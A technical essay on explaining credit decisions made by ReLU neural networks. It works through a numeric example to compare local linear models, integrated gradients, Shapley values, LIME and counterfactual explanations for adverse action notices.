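Formulas in different regions can also be nearly the same. Sudjianto and colleagues found that many of the FICO network's formulas had similar coefficients. Several even ranked the whole training set better than they ranked the borrowers in their own regions. Regions with similar formulas can be merged to simplify the network. Because of this similarity, the number of regions is a poor measure of how much explanations vary, so the lender has to compare the coefficients.

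Sudjianto and colleagues restrict local interpretation to regions with a reasonable number of records, and they doubt that the formulas for other regions describe borrowers reliably. Even if a region has only one borrower, its formula shows exactly how the network scored her, so it can support the reasons in her adverse action notice. The validation team has more cause to worry, because if everybody in a region repaid, the team cannot tell from their records whether the network is right to penalise high utilisation among such people.

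Özkan and Hirsch used fairly small networks, with two layers of 64 units, on the tumour data. They counted the boundaries crossed by straight lines between patients whose records were not used in training. Before training, a line between two malignant cases crossed about 46 boundaries on average, and a line between a malignant and a benign case crossed about 71. Training reduced the first number by 24%, to roughly 35, and raised the second by 19%, to roughly 84. The pattern held in all 50 combinations of data split and starting weights.

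So training made the network simpler among patients with the same diagnosis and more complicated between the two groups. If credit networks behave the same way, formulas change most often between typical good and bad risks. Applicants who narrowly miss approval are likely to fall in that region, and they are the people most likely to act on an explanation.

### Why there are so many regions

A network with N hidden units has at most 2^N activation patterns, as Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014) note in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*. They also show that the number of linear regions can grow exponentially with the number of layers. A layer can map several separate areas of the input space to the same outputs, as if folding the space, and any bend that a later layer adds then appears in each of those areas.

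The number of linear regions can grow exponentially with the number of units, but only if the weights are carefully chosen. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) discuss a network whose output is a zigzag with 2^n teeth, using only 3n + 4 units (34 units for 1,024 teeth). When they added slight random noise to its weights, most of the teeth disappeared. They prove that in networks with random starting weights, the average number of regions along a line grows only in proportion to the number of units. In their experiments on handwritten digits, the number stayed close to that level throughout training.

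Their other paper extends the result to whole regions. It suggests that a network with N units and d features has at most about N^d / d! regions on average, however many layers it has. On two-dimensional slices through the space of digit images, the count started near N² / 2 and changed little during training. The three networks with 160 units in the table above also fit this result. Their number of occupied regions rose from 64 to 530 to 7,423 as the number of features rose from 1 to 2 to 35, although the FICO data also had more records.

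Even "surprisingly few" regions can far outnumber the applicants, so each applicant could fall in a different region. For a credit network with 200 units and 20 features, the maximum of 2^200 regions is about 10^60, and the estimate of N^d / d! is about 4 × 10^27.

The regions are correspondingly narrow. In the digit experiments, the average distance to the nearest boundary stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N during training. If the same range applied to the 200-unit network, a typical applicant would be less than a hundredth of a standard deviation from a boundary. The constants could well differ for credit data, but distances in a network of this size should still be much smaller than the 0.354 in the four-unit example.

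Stargalla and colleagues prove that no efficient method can exactly count the regions of every network, even with one hidden layer, unless widely held conjectures about computation are wrong. With two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether a network has more than one region is hard. The validation team therefore can't expect a complete list of regions for a large network, but it can check a single applicant without one, because the distance calculation uses only her own pattern.

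The lender can also examine the regions next to hers. Gaines and Bi prove that a region has on average at most 2d neighbours, where d is the number of input features, regardless of the network's width and depth. With 20 features, the average is at most 40. Regions that contain data tend to have more neighbours than empty ones, so the average for real applicants may be somewhat higher. After discarding redundant conditions, the lender can switch one unit at each remaining face, recompute the formula and see what changes.

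### Unstable coefficients in very deep networks

In very deep networks, the coefficients can change almost at random from one input to the next. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) built networks with one input variable and 200 units per layer, and calculated the gradient at 256 evenly spaced values of that variable. The gradient changed gradually with the input in a network with one hidden layer, but looked like white noise in a network with 24 layers, where the gradient at one input was nearly unrelated to the gradient at the next.

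The correlation between the gradients at two inputs depends on how many active units the inputs share. Suppose half the units in each layer are active for one applicant, half for another, and a quarter for both. At each layer, half of the first applicant's active units are also active for the second, so after L layers, 1/2^L of the first applicant's active paths are also active for the second. With random weights, paths that are active for only one applicant add nothing to the correlation between their gradients, so the correlation is 1/2^L. That is 0.25 for two layers, 0.06 for four, and less than one in ten million for 24.

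Residual connections slow the decline considerably. Balduzzi and colleagues calculated a correlation of 0.7 after 100 layers when they combined residual connections with batch normalisation and scaled each block's contribution to a tenth. The local linear model remains exact in such networks, so a lender that wants many layers could use residual connections to get steadier explanations.

The analysis describes networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect the problem to lessen during training. It also assumes that the two inputs share no more active units than chance would produce, but similar applicants would share many more. The result is therefore weak evidence of instability in a trained credit network with two hidden layers.

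### Training for larger regions

A lender can also train the network in a way that pushes boundaries away from the training records. Lee and colleagues do this by adding a penalty to the usual training error. For every hidden unit and training record, the penalty grows with ‖w‖² and with how far the absolute value of the unit's weighted sum falls below 1. Both parts encourage a larger distance between the record and the unit's boundary, because that distance is the absolute value of the weighted sum divided by ‖w‖.

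They tested it on handwritten digits, using 10,000 test images:

| Training | Accuracy | Median distance to a boundary | Regions containing the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 0.0006 | 10,000 |
| With the penalty | 98% | 0.0092 | 9,986 |
| With a stronger setting | 97% | 0.0297 | 8,523 |

The first setting made the median distance 15 times larger without reducing accuracy, and the stronger one made it about 50 times larger but lowered accuracy by one percentage point. Almost every image still had its own region under the first setting. The penalty makes each explanation hold over a wider range of changes, but it does little to give similar cases the same explanation. Under the stronger setting, some images shared regions, including 1s and 7s that looked alike.

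The full penalty made each training step about 20 times slower. A version that estimated the penalty from three randomly chosen pixels took about twice as long as ordinary training and gave comparable results. On a large image network, where exact distances required too much computation, the method reduced the typical change in gradients between nearby images by only about 6%, and accuracy was slightly higher.

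*Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) uses a related penalty that pushes both the region's boundary and the decision boundary away from the input, in order to guarantee that small changes to the input cannot reverse the decision. With ordinary training, the regions were too small for any useful guarantee.

The training objective also affects the number of regions. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026) trained the same network in several ways and counted regions on a two-dimensional slice near the data. On handwritten digits, an ordinary classifier had 12,817 regions and 88% accuracy, while SimSiam, which learns without labels by matching altered copies of each image, had 3,653 regions and 79% accuracy. But fewer regions need not mean worse predictions. On clothing pictures, a method that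 pulls images of the same class together had about half as many regions as the classifier and was slightly more accurate, at 82% against 80%.

All of these experiments used images or sound. A lender would have to repeat them on its own loans, comparing distances and accuracy on records kept out of training.

### Three checks for one decision

Before relying on an applicant's formula, the lender can run three checks:

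1. Find the distance to the nearest change of formula, and the range over which each feature can move alone. Skip any boundary where the coefficients stay the same, and continue the search on the other side. For a yes-or-no feature, such as owning a home, change the answer and recompute the formula, since a distance in standard deviations means nothing there.
2. Count the past borrowers who share the formula, and look at how many repaid. Sudjianto and colleagues suggest 30 records as a possible dividing line between small and large groups when merging regions. Below it, or if all the outcomes are the same, the coefficients still describe the network, but there is little evidence that they describe borrowers.
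3. Compare the coefficients with those across each face of the region and those of the most similar past applicants. Record any feature whose sign reverses and the largest change in each coefficient. Cosine similarity, which Chu and colleagues used to compare explanations, is undefined when all the coefficients in one formula are zero.

For the refused applicant, the first check gives a distance of 0.354 and the separate ranges for income, utilisation and credit history. The second depends on the lender's records. In the third, her coefficients (0, −3, 3) all become zero across the plane of g₂ and change to (2, −7, 5) across the plane of g₁. So a one standard deviation change in utilisation does not always change her score by three points, and income can affect it. But the coefficient of utilisation is zero or negative in all five of the network's formulas, so the lender can tell her that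 using less of her credit will never lower her score.

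## Ranking the reasons for a decision: local coefficients, integrated gradients, Shapley values and LIME

The refused applicant's formula has coefficients of 0 for income, −3 for utilisation and 3 for credit history. The lender must name the principal reasons for its refusal, and these coefficients do not show whether utilisation or history should come first. Each one gives the effect of a change of one standard deviation, but the applicant may be much further from approved applicants on one feature than on another. The lender therefore has to decide whom to compare her with before it can rank the reasons.

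### From coefficients to contributions

Ranking features by coefficient size fails because the size depends on the units. Suppose one standard deviation is 30 percentage points for utilisation and five years for credit history. The coefficients are then −0.1 per percentage point and 0.6 per year, which makes history look six times as important. If history is measured in months instead, its coefficient is 0.05 and it looks half as important as utilisation. Multiplying each coefficient by the difference between the applicant's value and a reference value removes this dependence on units, because the units cancel and the result is in points of the score.

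The simplest reference point is zero, which represents the average applicant because the lender standardised the features. The contributions are 0 × 0.4 = 0 for income, −3 × 1.0 = −3 for utilisation and 3 × (−0.5) = −1.5 for history, so utilisation contributes most. They add up to −4.5, but the average applicant scores 1 and the refused applicant −2.5, so the actual difference is −3.5. The contributions overstate the difference because they use only the formula for the refused applicant's region, and the average applicant is in a different region.

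Regulation B's first method compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the pass mark. Consider an approved applicant with the values (1.0, 0.8, 0.1), whose score is exactly 0. The refused applicant's income is 0.6 lower, her utilisation 0.2 higher and her credit history 0.6 shorter. The lender could multiply these differences by the coefficients from either person's region:

| Coefficients used | Income | Utilisation | History | Sum |
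|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant's (0, −3, 3) | 0 | −0.6 | −1.8 | −2.4 |
| Approved applicant's (2, −4, 2) | −1.2 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −3.2 |
| True gap | | | | −2.5 |

History now ranks first by a wide margin and income contributes nothing if we use her own coefficients, but the two tie for first if we use the approved applicant's. Each formula is exact in its own region, but neither holds all the way from one applicant to the other. Integrated gradients and Shapley values address this by tracking how the score changes across the regions in between.

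### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients move in a straight line from the reference point to the applicant, changing all the features together. The attribution for a feature is the total difference in that feature multiplied by its average coefficient along the line. In symbols, with x for the applicant and x′ for the reference point, the attribution of feature i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂s/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

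where t is the fraction of the line covered so far. In a ReLU network, the coefficients are constant within each region and jump at the boundaries, so the integral is just a weighted average of the coefficients of the local linear models on the line. The weights are the shares of the line that lie in each region.

In the example, the line from the approved applicant to the refused one crosses two boundaries. The weighted sum of g₁ is 0.5 − 1.6t, so that unit switches off at t = 0.3125. The weighted sum of g₂ is −0.3 + 0.8t, so that unit switches on at t = 0.375.

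| Part of the line | Share | Coefficients | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved applicant's region | 31.25% | (2, −4, 2) | −1.0 |
| Flat region | 6.25% | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Refused applicant's region | 62.5% | (0, −3, 3) | −1.5 |

The average coefficients are 0.625, −3.125 and 2.5. Multiplying them by the differences of −0.6, 0.2 and −0.6 gives attributions of −0.375 for income, −0.625 for utilisation and −1.5 for history, which add up to −2.5. These attributions are also a weighted sum of the two earlier calculations, with a weight of 31.25% on the approved applicant's formula and 62.5% on the refused applicant's.

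Sudjianto and colleagues criticise integrated gradients as an approximation that cannot guarantee consistent interpretations. This criticism applies to the usual software, which estimates the average from coefficients at evenly spaced points. With five points in this example, two would fall in the first region and three in the last, and the attributions would add up to −2.72. But a lender with the weights can compute every crossing exactly, as above, and so calculate the average exactly. Hanin and Rolnick's results on regions along a line suggest that the number of crossings grows roughly with the number of hidden units, so this is feasible even for large credit networks.

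A more serious weakness is that the line passes through applicants who could not exist. If the approved applicant owns her home (1) and the refused one does not (0), the points between them have home ownership values such as 0.7 or 0.3. The network's scores for these inputs affect the attributions, although no applicant in the training data had such values.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values avoid fractional values for yes-or-no features such as home ownership, because they switch each feature from the reference value to the applicant's value in a single step. The effect of a switch depends on which features have already changed, so the method averages over every possible order. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, derive the rule from the case of two features. They measure the effect of changing the first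 feature twice, once with the second feature at the refused applicant's value and once with it at the approved applicant's value, and average the two results. With more features, this becomes a formula that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains of a cooperative game among its players.

With three features there are six orders. Starting from the approved applicant at (1.0, 0.8, 0.1), they produce these changes in the score:

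| Order of switching | Income | Utilisation | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, utilisation, history | −1.0 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Income, history, utilisation | −1.0 | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| Utilisation, income, history | −0.2 | −0.8 | −1.5 |
| Utilisation, history, income | 0 | −0.8 | −1.7 |
| History, income, utilisation | 0 | −0.6 | −1.9 |
| History, utilisation, income | 0 | −0.6 | −1.9 |
| Average | −0.367 | −0.567 | −1.567 |

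Every row adds up to −2.5, and so does the average. Income ranks first in one of the orders and contributes nothing in three.

The local linear models show why the effect of lowering income depends on the order in which the features change. If income changes first, it falls from 1.0 to 0.4 while the other features keep the approved applicant's values. Its coefficient is 2 until income reaches 0.5, where g₁ switches off, and 0 after that, so the score falls by 1. If history changes first, g₁ is already off when income changes, so lowering income has no effect on the score. Shapley values also use regions that the straight line of integrated gradients misses. When history changes first, the input passes through the region where all four units are on, with the formula 2x₁ − 7x₂ + 5x₃ + 4, before reaching the region where the refused applicant's formula applies.

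Both methods add up the effects of the local linear models along a route between the two applicants. Integrated gradients follow the straight line, while Shapley values average over all the routes that change one feature at a time. If the network used the same linear formula for every applicant, the route would make no difference, and both methods would score each feature as its coefficient times the difference between the applicants' values.

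The calculation needs the score of every mixture of the two applicants' values, or 8 scores for three features and about a million for 20. Nair and colleagues consider up to about 20 features manageable. Some of the mixtures describe people who could not exist, such as a 25-year-old with a 30-year credit history.

SHAP applies Shapley's formula but, in the definition that Nair and colleagues give, replaces the single reference person with an average over a population. In one common version, the features that have not been switched take their values from a sample of real applicants, called the background data. The result is the average of the Shapley values computed against each person in that sample, so a lender that accepts the software's default sample has chosen its reference point without noticing.

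Another version fills in the missing features from people who resemble the applicant on the features already known. This produces more realistic mixtures, but it can also assign importance to a feature the network ignores if that feature is correlated with one the network uses. A US lender should avoid this version for its notices, because the reasons must relate to factors the system scored.

As with the gradient, the lender should apply either method to the score, not the probability. On the probability scale, the Shapley values for income and utilisation in the example are −0.084 and −0.090, which makes them look almost equally important. On the score, income's Shapley value is only about two-thirds of utilisation's.

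### LIME

LIME fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one applicant. In its usual form for tables of figures, it proceeds as follows:

1. Create several thousand altered copies of the applicant by changing her features at random.
2. Run the network on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to her.
4. Fit a linear formula to the outputs by weighted regression, and report its coefficients.

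If the copies and their weights both follow bell curves around the applicant, and the regression doesn't penalize large coefficients, then each LIME coefficient for a ReLU network approaches an average of that feature's exact coefficients over the regions where the copies fall, as the number of copies grows. Each region is weighted by the total weight of the copies in it.

The spread of the copies therefore determines the explanation. For the refused applicant, the formulas would be roughly these:

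| Spread after weighting (standard deviations) | Income | Utilisation | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0 | −3.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | −3.0 | 2.6 |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | −2.9 | 2.3 |

If the copies are narrowly spread, nearly all of them are in her region and LIME reproduces her local linear model. With a wider spread, some copies fall in regions where income affects the score, so income gets a positive coefficient. That is useful information about the regions around hers, but it would be wrong to tell her that a slightly higher income would have raised her score. LIME does not determine which spread is right.

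LIME's coefficients also need a reference point before they can rank reasons. With the spread of 0.5 and the approved applicant at (1.0, 0.8, 0.1) as the reference, they give contributions of about −0.22 for income, −0.60 for utilisation and −1.57 for history. These total −2.39, close to the true gap of −2.5, but LIME doesn't guarantee a close match. Nair and colleagues reject LIME for adverse action notices because one linear formula may fit badly when the refused and approved applicants are far apart. A lender that has the network's weights also gains little from estimating an average of the local formulas, because it can compute each one exactly.

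### The reference point can matter more than the method

In the example, integrated gradients and Shapley values produce the same ranking when the reference is the approved applicant. They also agree when the reference is the average applicant, but the ranking is different. A third reference, the applicant at (0, 0, −0.5), shows how sensitive the ranking is to the choice of reference. He has average income and utilisation and the same short credit history as the refused applicant, and he also scores exactly 0.

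| Reference point | Method | Income | Utilisation | History | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant (0, 0, 0) | Integrated gradients | 0.381 | −2.905 | −0.976 | −3.5 |
| | Shapley values | 0.400 | −2.650 | −1.250 | −3.5 |
| Approved (1.0, 0.8, 0.1) | Integrated gradients | −0.375 | −0.625 | −1.500 | −2.5 |
| | Shapley values | −0.367 | −0.567 | −1.567 | −2.5 |
| Approved (0, 0, −0.5) | Integrated gradients | 0.250 | −2.750 | 0 | −2.5 |
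| | Shapley values | 0.400 | −2.900 | 0 | −2.5 |

The explanation changes depending on which of two people, both of whom barely passed, the refused applicant is compared with. She lost most of her points on history compared with the first, but none compared with the second, whose history is as short as hers. The sign of income's contribution also changes, because she earns less than the first and more than the second.

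Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, found the same effect in simulated credit records. They trained a boosted-tree model and computed Shapley values for 400 declined applicants in each of five simulations, comparing each applicant with 50 people who had barely passed. Choosing those 50 people for their similarity to the applicant, rather than at random, changed the leading reason for 32% of the applicants. Replacing the trained model with the true risk formula changed it for about 7%, so the choice of reference people mattered much more than the model's errors.

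One of their applicants had an account more than 90 days overdue and was using 53% of her credit limit. The randomly chosen people also used 53% of their limits on average, but only about half had ever paid late. Compared with them, late payments added 1.87 to her log-odds of default, while her use of revolving credit (such as credit cards) slightly reduced it. The people chosen for similarity had all paid late at some point but used only 27% of their limits on average. Compared with them, revolving credit added 1.14 and late payments 0.61. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this case because the change was unusually large, and the data are artificial, so a real portfolio may show a smaller effect.

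Comparing the applicant with people who resemble her shows what separated her from others in her position who got the loan. But it also plays down any problem they share with her, which here was the overdue account. The CFPB's comments describe averages over all applicants who barely passed, not just those who resemble the applicant, so the random sample seems closer to the official method. Other methods are acceptable if their results are "substantially similar", but a method that changes a third of the leading reasons seems unlikely to meet that test.

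A reference person who passed easily causes a different problem. Nair and colleagues demonstrated their procedure on a neural network trained on 50,000 simulated credit card customers, refusing applications with a default probability above 0.25. Their reference person, built from a percentile of each feature, had a default probability of only 0.016. One refused applicant had a probability of 0.294, so she missed approval by about 0.22 in log-odds, but her attributions explained the full gap of 3.24 between her and the reference person. The age of her oldest credit product accounted for 59.5% of that gap and recent credit inquiries for 31.2%. Most of this describes how she differs from an excellent customer, though approval didn't require her to be one. Nair and colleagues also allow other references, including the nearest point on the decision boundary, the kind Shanklin and colleagues favour.

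The lender should compute the attributions against each barely approved applicant separately and then average the attributions, as Sudjianto and Burakov did. Averaging the applicants into one typical person first can produce someone who is not barely approved. For example, the approved applicant at (1.0, 0.8, 0.1) and another at (0, 0.5, 1.0) both score exactly 0, but the person halfway between them, at (0.5, 0.65, 0.55), scores 0.5 because the network uses different formulas for the two applicants.

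This calculation is also the best candidate for extending the official method from scorecards to networks. On a scorecard, each factor has its own points, and the Shapley value of a factor is the refused applicant's points minus the reference applicant's. Averaging this difference over everyone who barely passed gives the comparison that the comments describe. In a network, factors have no points of their own, so the lender cannot run the official method and check that the results are similar. It can only argue that its method gives the official answer wherever that answer exists. This is also true of integrated gradients, so the lender cannot use this argument to choose between the two.

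### Correlated features

Credit files often contain several measures of nearly the same thing, and a network may spread its weight among them in ways that make no sense to an applicant. Nair and colleagues' second refused applicant had four accounts at least 30 days overdue. Three overlapping measures of overdue debt contributed 1.850, 1.712 and 0.984 to the gap in her log-odds of default, and credit age contributed 1.565. A notice with the four largest contributions would list overdue debt three times. If the network had spread its weight over ten such measures, each contribution might have been small enough for overdue debt to be left off the notice.

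Nair and colleagues avoid this by treating related features as one factor and switching them together. Overdue debt then contributes 4.476 and credit age 1.785, so the notice has two distinct reasons. The three separate values for overdue debt add up to 4.546, slightly more than the grouped value, so the lender has to recompute the Shapley values for the groups instead of adding the old ones.

Grouping features also prevents some impossible combinations of values. Sudjianto and Burakov treat credit limit, balance and utilisation as one block because utilisation is the balance divided by the limit, so replacing one alone would create a record that nobody could have. But grouping makes the notice less specific, and US law requires specific reasons. A large contribution from the block does not show whether the balance was too high or the limit too low. The lender would need to look within the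 block, for example by comparing the applicant's balance and limit with those of the approved applicants.

*The Attribution Impossibility* gives another reason to group features. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) consider features so strongly correlated that equally good models can rank them in opposite orders. They prove that no ranking of such features can at once reflect each model, stay the same when the lender retrains, and always place one feature above the other. The theorem concerns a feature's overall importance, not its share in one decision, so it matters more to the validation team than to the applicant. Still, if the order of two measures of debt depends on chance in training, the applicant learns little from a notice that ranks one above the other. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging over many retrained models and reporting ties.

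Correlation can also give weight to a feature that has nothing to do with repayment. Suppose that unpaid card debt predicts default, but the lender records only the balance on the December statement, which includes holiday shopping that most people pay off in January. If the file also contains holiday spending, the network can subtract it from the balance to recover the unpaid debt. Holiday spending then gets a positive coefficient, even if people who spend more on holidays repay no more often than anyone else. Statisticians call a feature like this a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) reviews proofs that gradients, integrated gradients, Shapley values and LIME can all give weight to suppressors.

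An applicant who spent little on holidays could therefore receive a notice with "holiday spending" among the reasons. The notice would be faithful, since the network scored that feature and she lost points on it, but it would not be evidence that people who spend little on holidays are bad risks. The validation team should check for such features before the lender uses the network, because the local linear model will report their coefficients as exactly as any others.

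Sudjianto and Burakov propose a separate measure of how much information a feature adds about default. Suppose an applicant has a 10% chance of default based on all her features except revolving credit, and a 20% chance once revolving credit is included. Her odds of default rise by a factor of 2.25. The natural logarithm of that factor, 0.81, is the conditional weight of evidence for revolving credit. Sudjianto and Burakov stress that this number is not an adverse action reason, because it describes borrowers and not the difference between two scores. A lender could use it to find features that lower applicants' scores by many points but add little information about default.

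### How often the methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms. 22 almost always used more than one method to explain a prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most considered two explanations to disagree if their top features differed, came in a different order or had different signs. Almost none compared the numbers themselves, because LIME reports coefficients while SHAP divides a prediction among the features.

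Krishna and colleagues turned these views into measures. Feature agreement, for example, is the fraction of the top k features that two explanations share. In the running example, with the approved applicant at (1.0, 0.8, 0.1) and k = 2, integrated gradients and Shapley values both select history and utilisation, so their agreement is 1. The applicant's coefficients select income and history, so their agreement with either method is 0.5. Krishna and colleagues tested six methods on four datasets, with models ranging from logistic regression to deep networks, and found that explanations often disagreed, whatever the type of model or data.

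They then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, the participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. One person interviewed earlier described two explanations of a loan denial, in which bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one and against it in the other. This person would trust the model's prediction only under the first explanation. That is a sensible way to judge the model, but it does not help to decide which explanation is correct. The network may have learned something odd about bankruptcy, and a data scientist who prefers the explanation that makes sense would miss this.

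Some of these disagreements arise because the methods measure different things, even though none of them is wrong. A gradient describes the effect of very small changes, LIME describes a neighbourhood whose size the user sets, and SHAP describes the difference from a reference population. In the running example, income has a gradient of exactly zero, a positive LIME coefficient, and a SHAP value that is negative or positive depending on the reference point. A lender that has decided what its notice should mean can discard the methods that measure something else, which leaves much less to reconcile.

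### What attributions that add up cannot show

Even after a lender has chosen a method and a reference point, the attributions may not show how the network treats people near the applicant. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the gap in scores, and linear if its attributions for the sum of two models equal the sum of its attributions for each model. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. For a sufficiently flexible class of models, conclusions drawn from such attributions about how the model responds to changes in a feature can be no better than random guesses.

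In the account-age network, which has one feature, the applicant with the two-year-old account gets an attribution of −1 relative to a reference applicant whose account is six years old. This is the whole gap between their scores. The attribution would still be −1 if the score began rising immediately after two years, or fell first, as long as both applicants' scores stayed the same. The applicant therefore can't use it to work out whether waiting a year would help.

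With several features, someone could change the network near the applicant without affecting her attributions. Suppose a developer adds the following function of utilisation to the credit network's score, using three extra hidden units:

−5 max(0, x₂ − 0.8) + 10 max(0, x₂ − 0.9) − 5 max(0, x₂ − 1.1)

The added function equals zero at utilisations of 0.8 and 1.0, the values for the approved and refused applicants. Both scores therefore stay the same, as do all the attributions from integrated gradients and Shapley values with the approved applicant as the reference. Utilisation still gets −0.625 or −0.567. But the function rises by 5 per standard deviation around the refused applicant, so her coefficient for utilisation changes from −3 to 2. In the altered network, using slightly more credit would raise her score, although both methods still give her high utilisation a negative attribution.

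The lender would see the change at once in her local linear model. Bilodeau and colleagues also find that the gradient is reliable for small enough changes. The coefficient of 2 holds only for utilisation between 0.9 and 1.1, so it doesn't help with larger changes. For those, they recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on inputs altered to test it, which can work better than a sophisticated attribution method.

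The theorem has important limits, some of which Bilodeau and colleagues point out. It does not apply to linear models. Their slope is the same everywhere, so dividing a feature's attribution by the difference in that feature gives its coefficient. Other restrictions on the model can also help. Nair and colleagues think every credit model should be monotone wherever experts expect it, so that, for example, more overdue accounts can never lower the predicted risk. In their demonstration, a network with such constraints also predicted slightly better on new data than one without them (AUC 0.797 against 0.787). If the credit network had to treat higher utilisation as a disadvantage, the developer could not have made the change above. The lender would know the direction of the effect from the constraint, without an attribution.

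The theorem also shows only that attributions can mislead, not how often they do in practice. Training on loan data is unlikely to produce a function that dips and rises within a fifth of a standard deviation, although trained networks do have many narrow regions. Even so, the lender can't rely on completeness as evidence that an attribution isn't misleading.

Supporters of Shapley values can also reply that a notice explains why this applicant scored lower than people who passed, not how small changes would affect the score. For that purpose, it seems right to require that the shares add up to the difference in scores. Shanklin and colleagues add that dividing a joint effect among the factors responsible avoids counting it in full several times. The official methods also compare scores between people rather than measure the response to a change. On this view, Bilodeau and colleagues have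 shown that attributions fail at a task lenders don't need them for.

This reply is fairly strong in law, but weaker as a description of how people use notices. Congress wanted refused applicants to be able to improve their credit standing, and someone who reads "credit utilisation" will probably assume that using less credit would help. Shanklin and colleagues observe that the rules require the actual principal reasons but do not define them as the factors with the largest shares. A lender that chooses to rank factors by Shapley values should therefore be able to justify that choice, including to an applicant who followed the notice and was refused again.

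One of Sudjianto and Burakov's results shows how this could go wrong. The applicant with the overdue account had a credit history of more than 24 years, while the randomly chosen people she was compared with averaged about seven. In that comparison, the age of her file added 0.40 to her log-odds of default, making it the second most important reason, because the simulation treats young files as less risky when utilisation is high. They built in that pattern on purpose and do not suggest that it holds for real borrowers. A notice that listed "length of credit history" would have been accurate and probably lawful, but she would almost certainly have concluded that her history was too short.

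### Calculating the reasons for one notice

A lender with a ReLU network could calculate the reasons for each refusal in five steps:

1. Group the features into factors that an applicant would recognise, and keep features linked by arithmetic, such as balance and limit, in the same group.
2. Select past applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, and use the same group for everyone who is refused until the network changes.
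3. Compute the Shapley values of the score against each of these people, and average them.
4. List the factors with the most negative averages, up to four, and leave out any with a positive or negligible one.
5. Run the network again with each listed factor changed to values typical of the people who passed. If the score does not rise, or if a different sample of them changes the order of the reasons, have someone review the notice before it goes out.

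Integrated gradients would also work in the third step if all the features are continuous. Shapley values are safer for files with yes-or-no features, and they are easier to explain to an examiner because every number in the calculation is the score of a specific combination of values. The local linear model gives the exact direction of each factor's effect close to the applicant, which the lender can add to the notice. The lender can also use it to check the software. If every mixture of the applicant's values and the reference person's lies in the applicant's own region, each feature's Shapley value must equal the applicant's coefficient for that feature times the difference between the two people's values.

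Suppose the lender's reference group contained only the two approved applicants at (1.0, 0.8, 0.1) and (0, 0, −0.5). The refused applicant's average Shapley values would be about 0.02 for income, −1.73 for utilisation and −0.78 for history, so her notice would list credit utilisation first and length of credit history second, and would not mention income. Lowering her utilisation to the first approved applicant's level would raise her score by 0.6, and lowering it to the second's would raise it by 3.3. Lengthening her history to match the first applicant's would raise her score by 1.5, while the second applicant has the same history as she does. A real lender would use many more people, because with only two the ranking depends heavily on who they are.

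## Finding what would have changed the decision

A notice that lists credit utilisation and length of credit history shows the refused applicant where she lost points, but she may care more about what would have got her the loan. A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have led to a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a lender telling a refused applicant who earns £30,000 a year that it would have approved her at £45,000. In their view, this can help her understand the decision, contest it if the income figure is wrong, and see what she might change before applying again. The EU ruling on credit assessments favours this kind of information.

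Wachter and colleagues also like counterfactuals because a lender can state them without describing the inside of its model. The lender still has to find a correct one, and it can get a badly wrong answer if it simply uses the applicant's local linear model to calculate which inputs would bring the score up to zero.

### Changing one feature at a time

The refused applicant has an income of 0.4, a utilisation of 1.0 and a credit history of −0.5, and her formula is −3x₂ + 3x₃ + 2. Suppose she changes one feature and keeps the other two as they are:

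| Feature | Value now | Formula predicts approval at | Network approves at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 1.0 | 0.167 or less | 0.2 or less |
| Income | 0.4 | no value | 2.75 or more |
| Credit history | −0.5 | 0.333 or more | no value |

For utilisation, the formula is nearly right by luck. As standardised utilisation falls, the score rises by 3 points per standard deviation until utilisation reaches 0.5, where g₂ switches off. The score then stays at −1 until g₁ switches on at 0.45, then rises by 4 points per standard deviation. The effects of the flat and steeper stretches on the required cut almost cancel out. If one standard deviation is 30 percentage points, she has to cut her utilisation by 24 percentage points, while the formula gives 25.

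The formula gives income a coefficient of zero, which implies that no pay rise would help. But in the network, g₁ switches on once her income passes 1.5, and the score reaches zero at 2.75. Income could therefore make a difference, though few people could raise theirs by the 2.35 standard deviations required.

The formula does worst on credit history. It predicts approval at 0.333, a wait of about four years and two months if one standard deviation is five years, but the network's score there is −1. The score stays at −1 until her history reaches 0.6, then climbs to −0.2 at 1.0, where h₂ switches off. A longer history has no effect beyond that point, so if nothing else changed, the lender would refuse her however long she waited.

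Yet history was the top-ranked reason when the lender compared her with the approved applicant at (1.0, 0.8, 0.1), under both integrated gradients and Shapley values. The ranking is correct as a comparison, but having his history would raise her score only to −1. An applicant who sees "length of credit history" at the top of her notice will probably conclude that she only needs to wait, and she may put off paying down her cards, which is the one change that would work by itself. If the lender recorded her history wrongly, correcting it would not have got her the loan either. A lender that ranks reasons by comparison should therefore tell applicants separately which changes would lead to approval.

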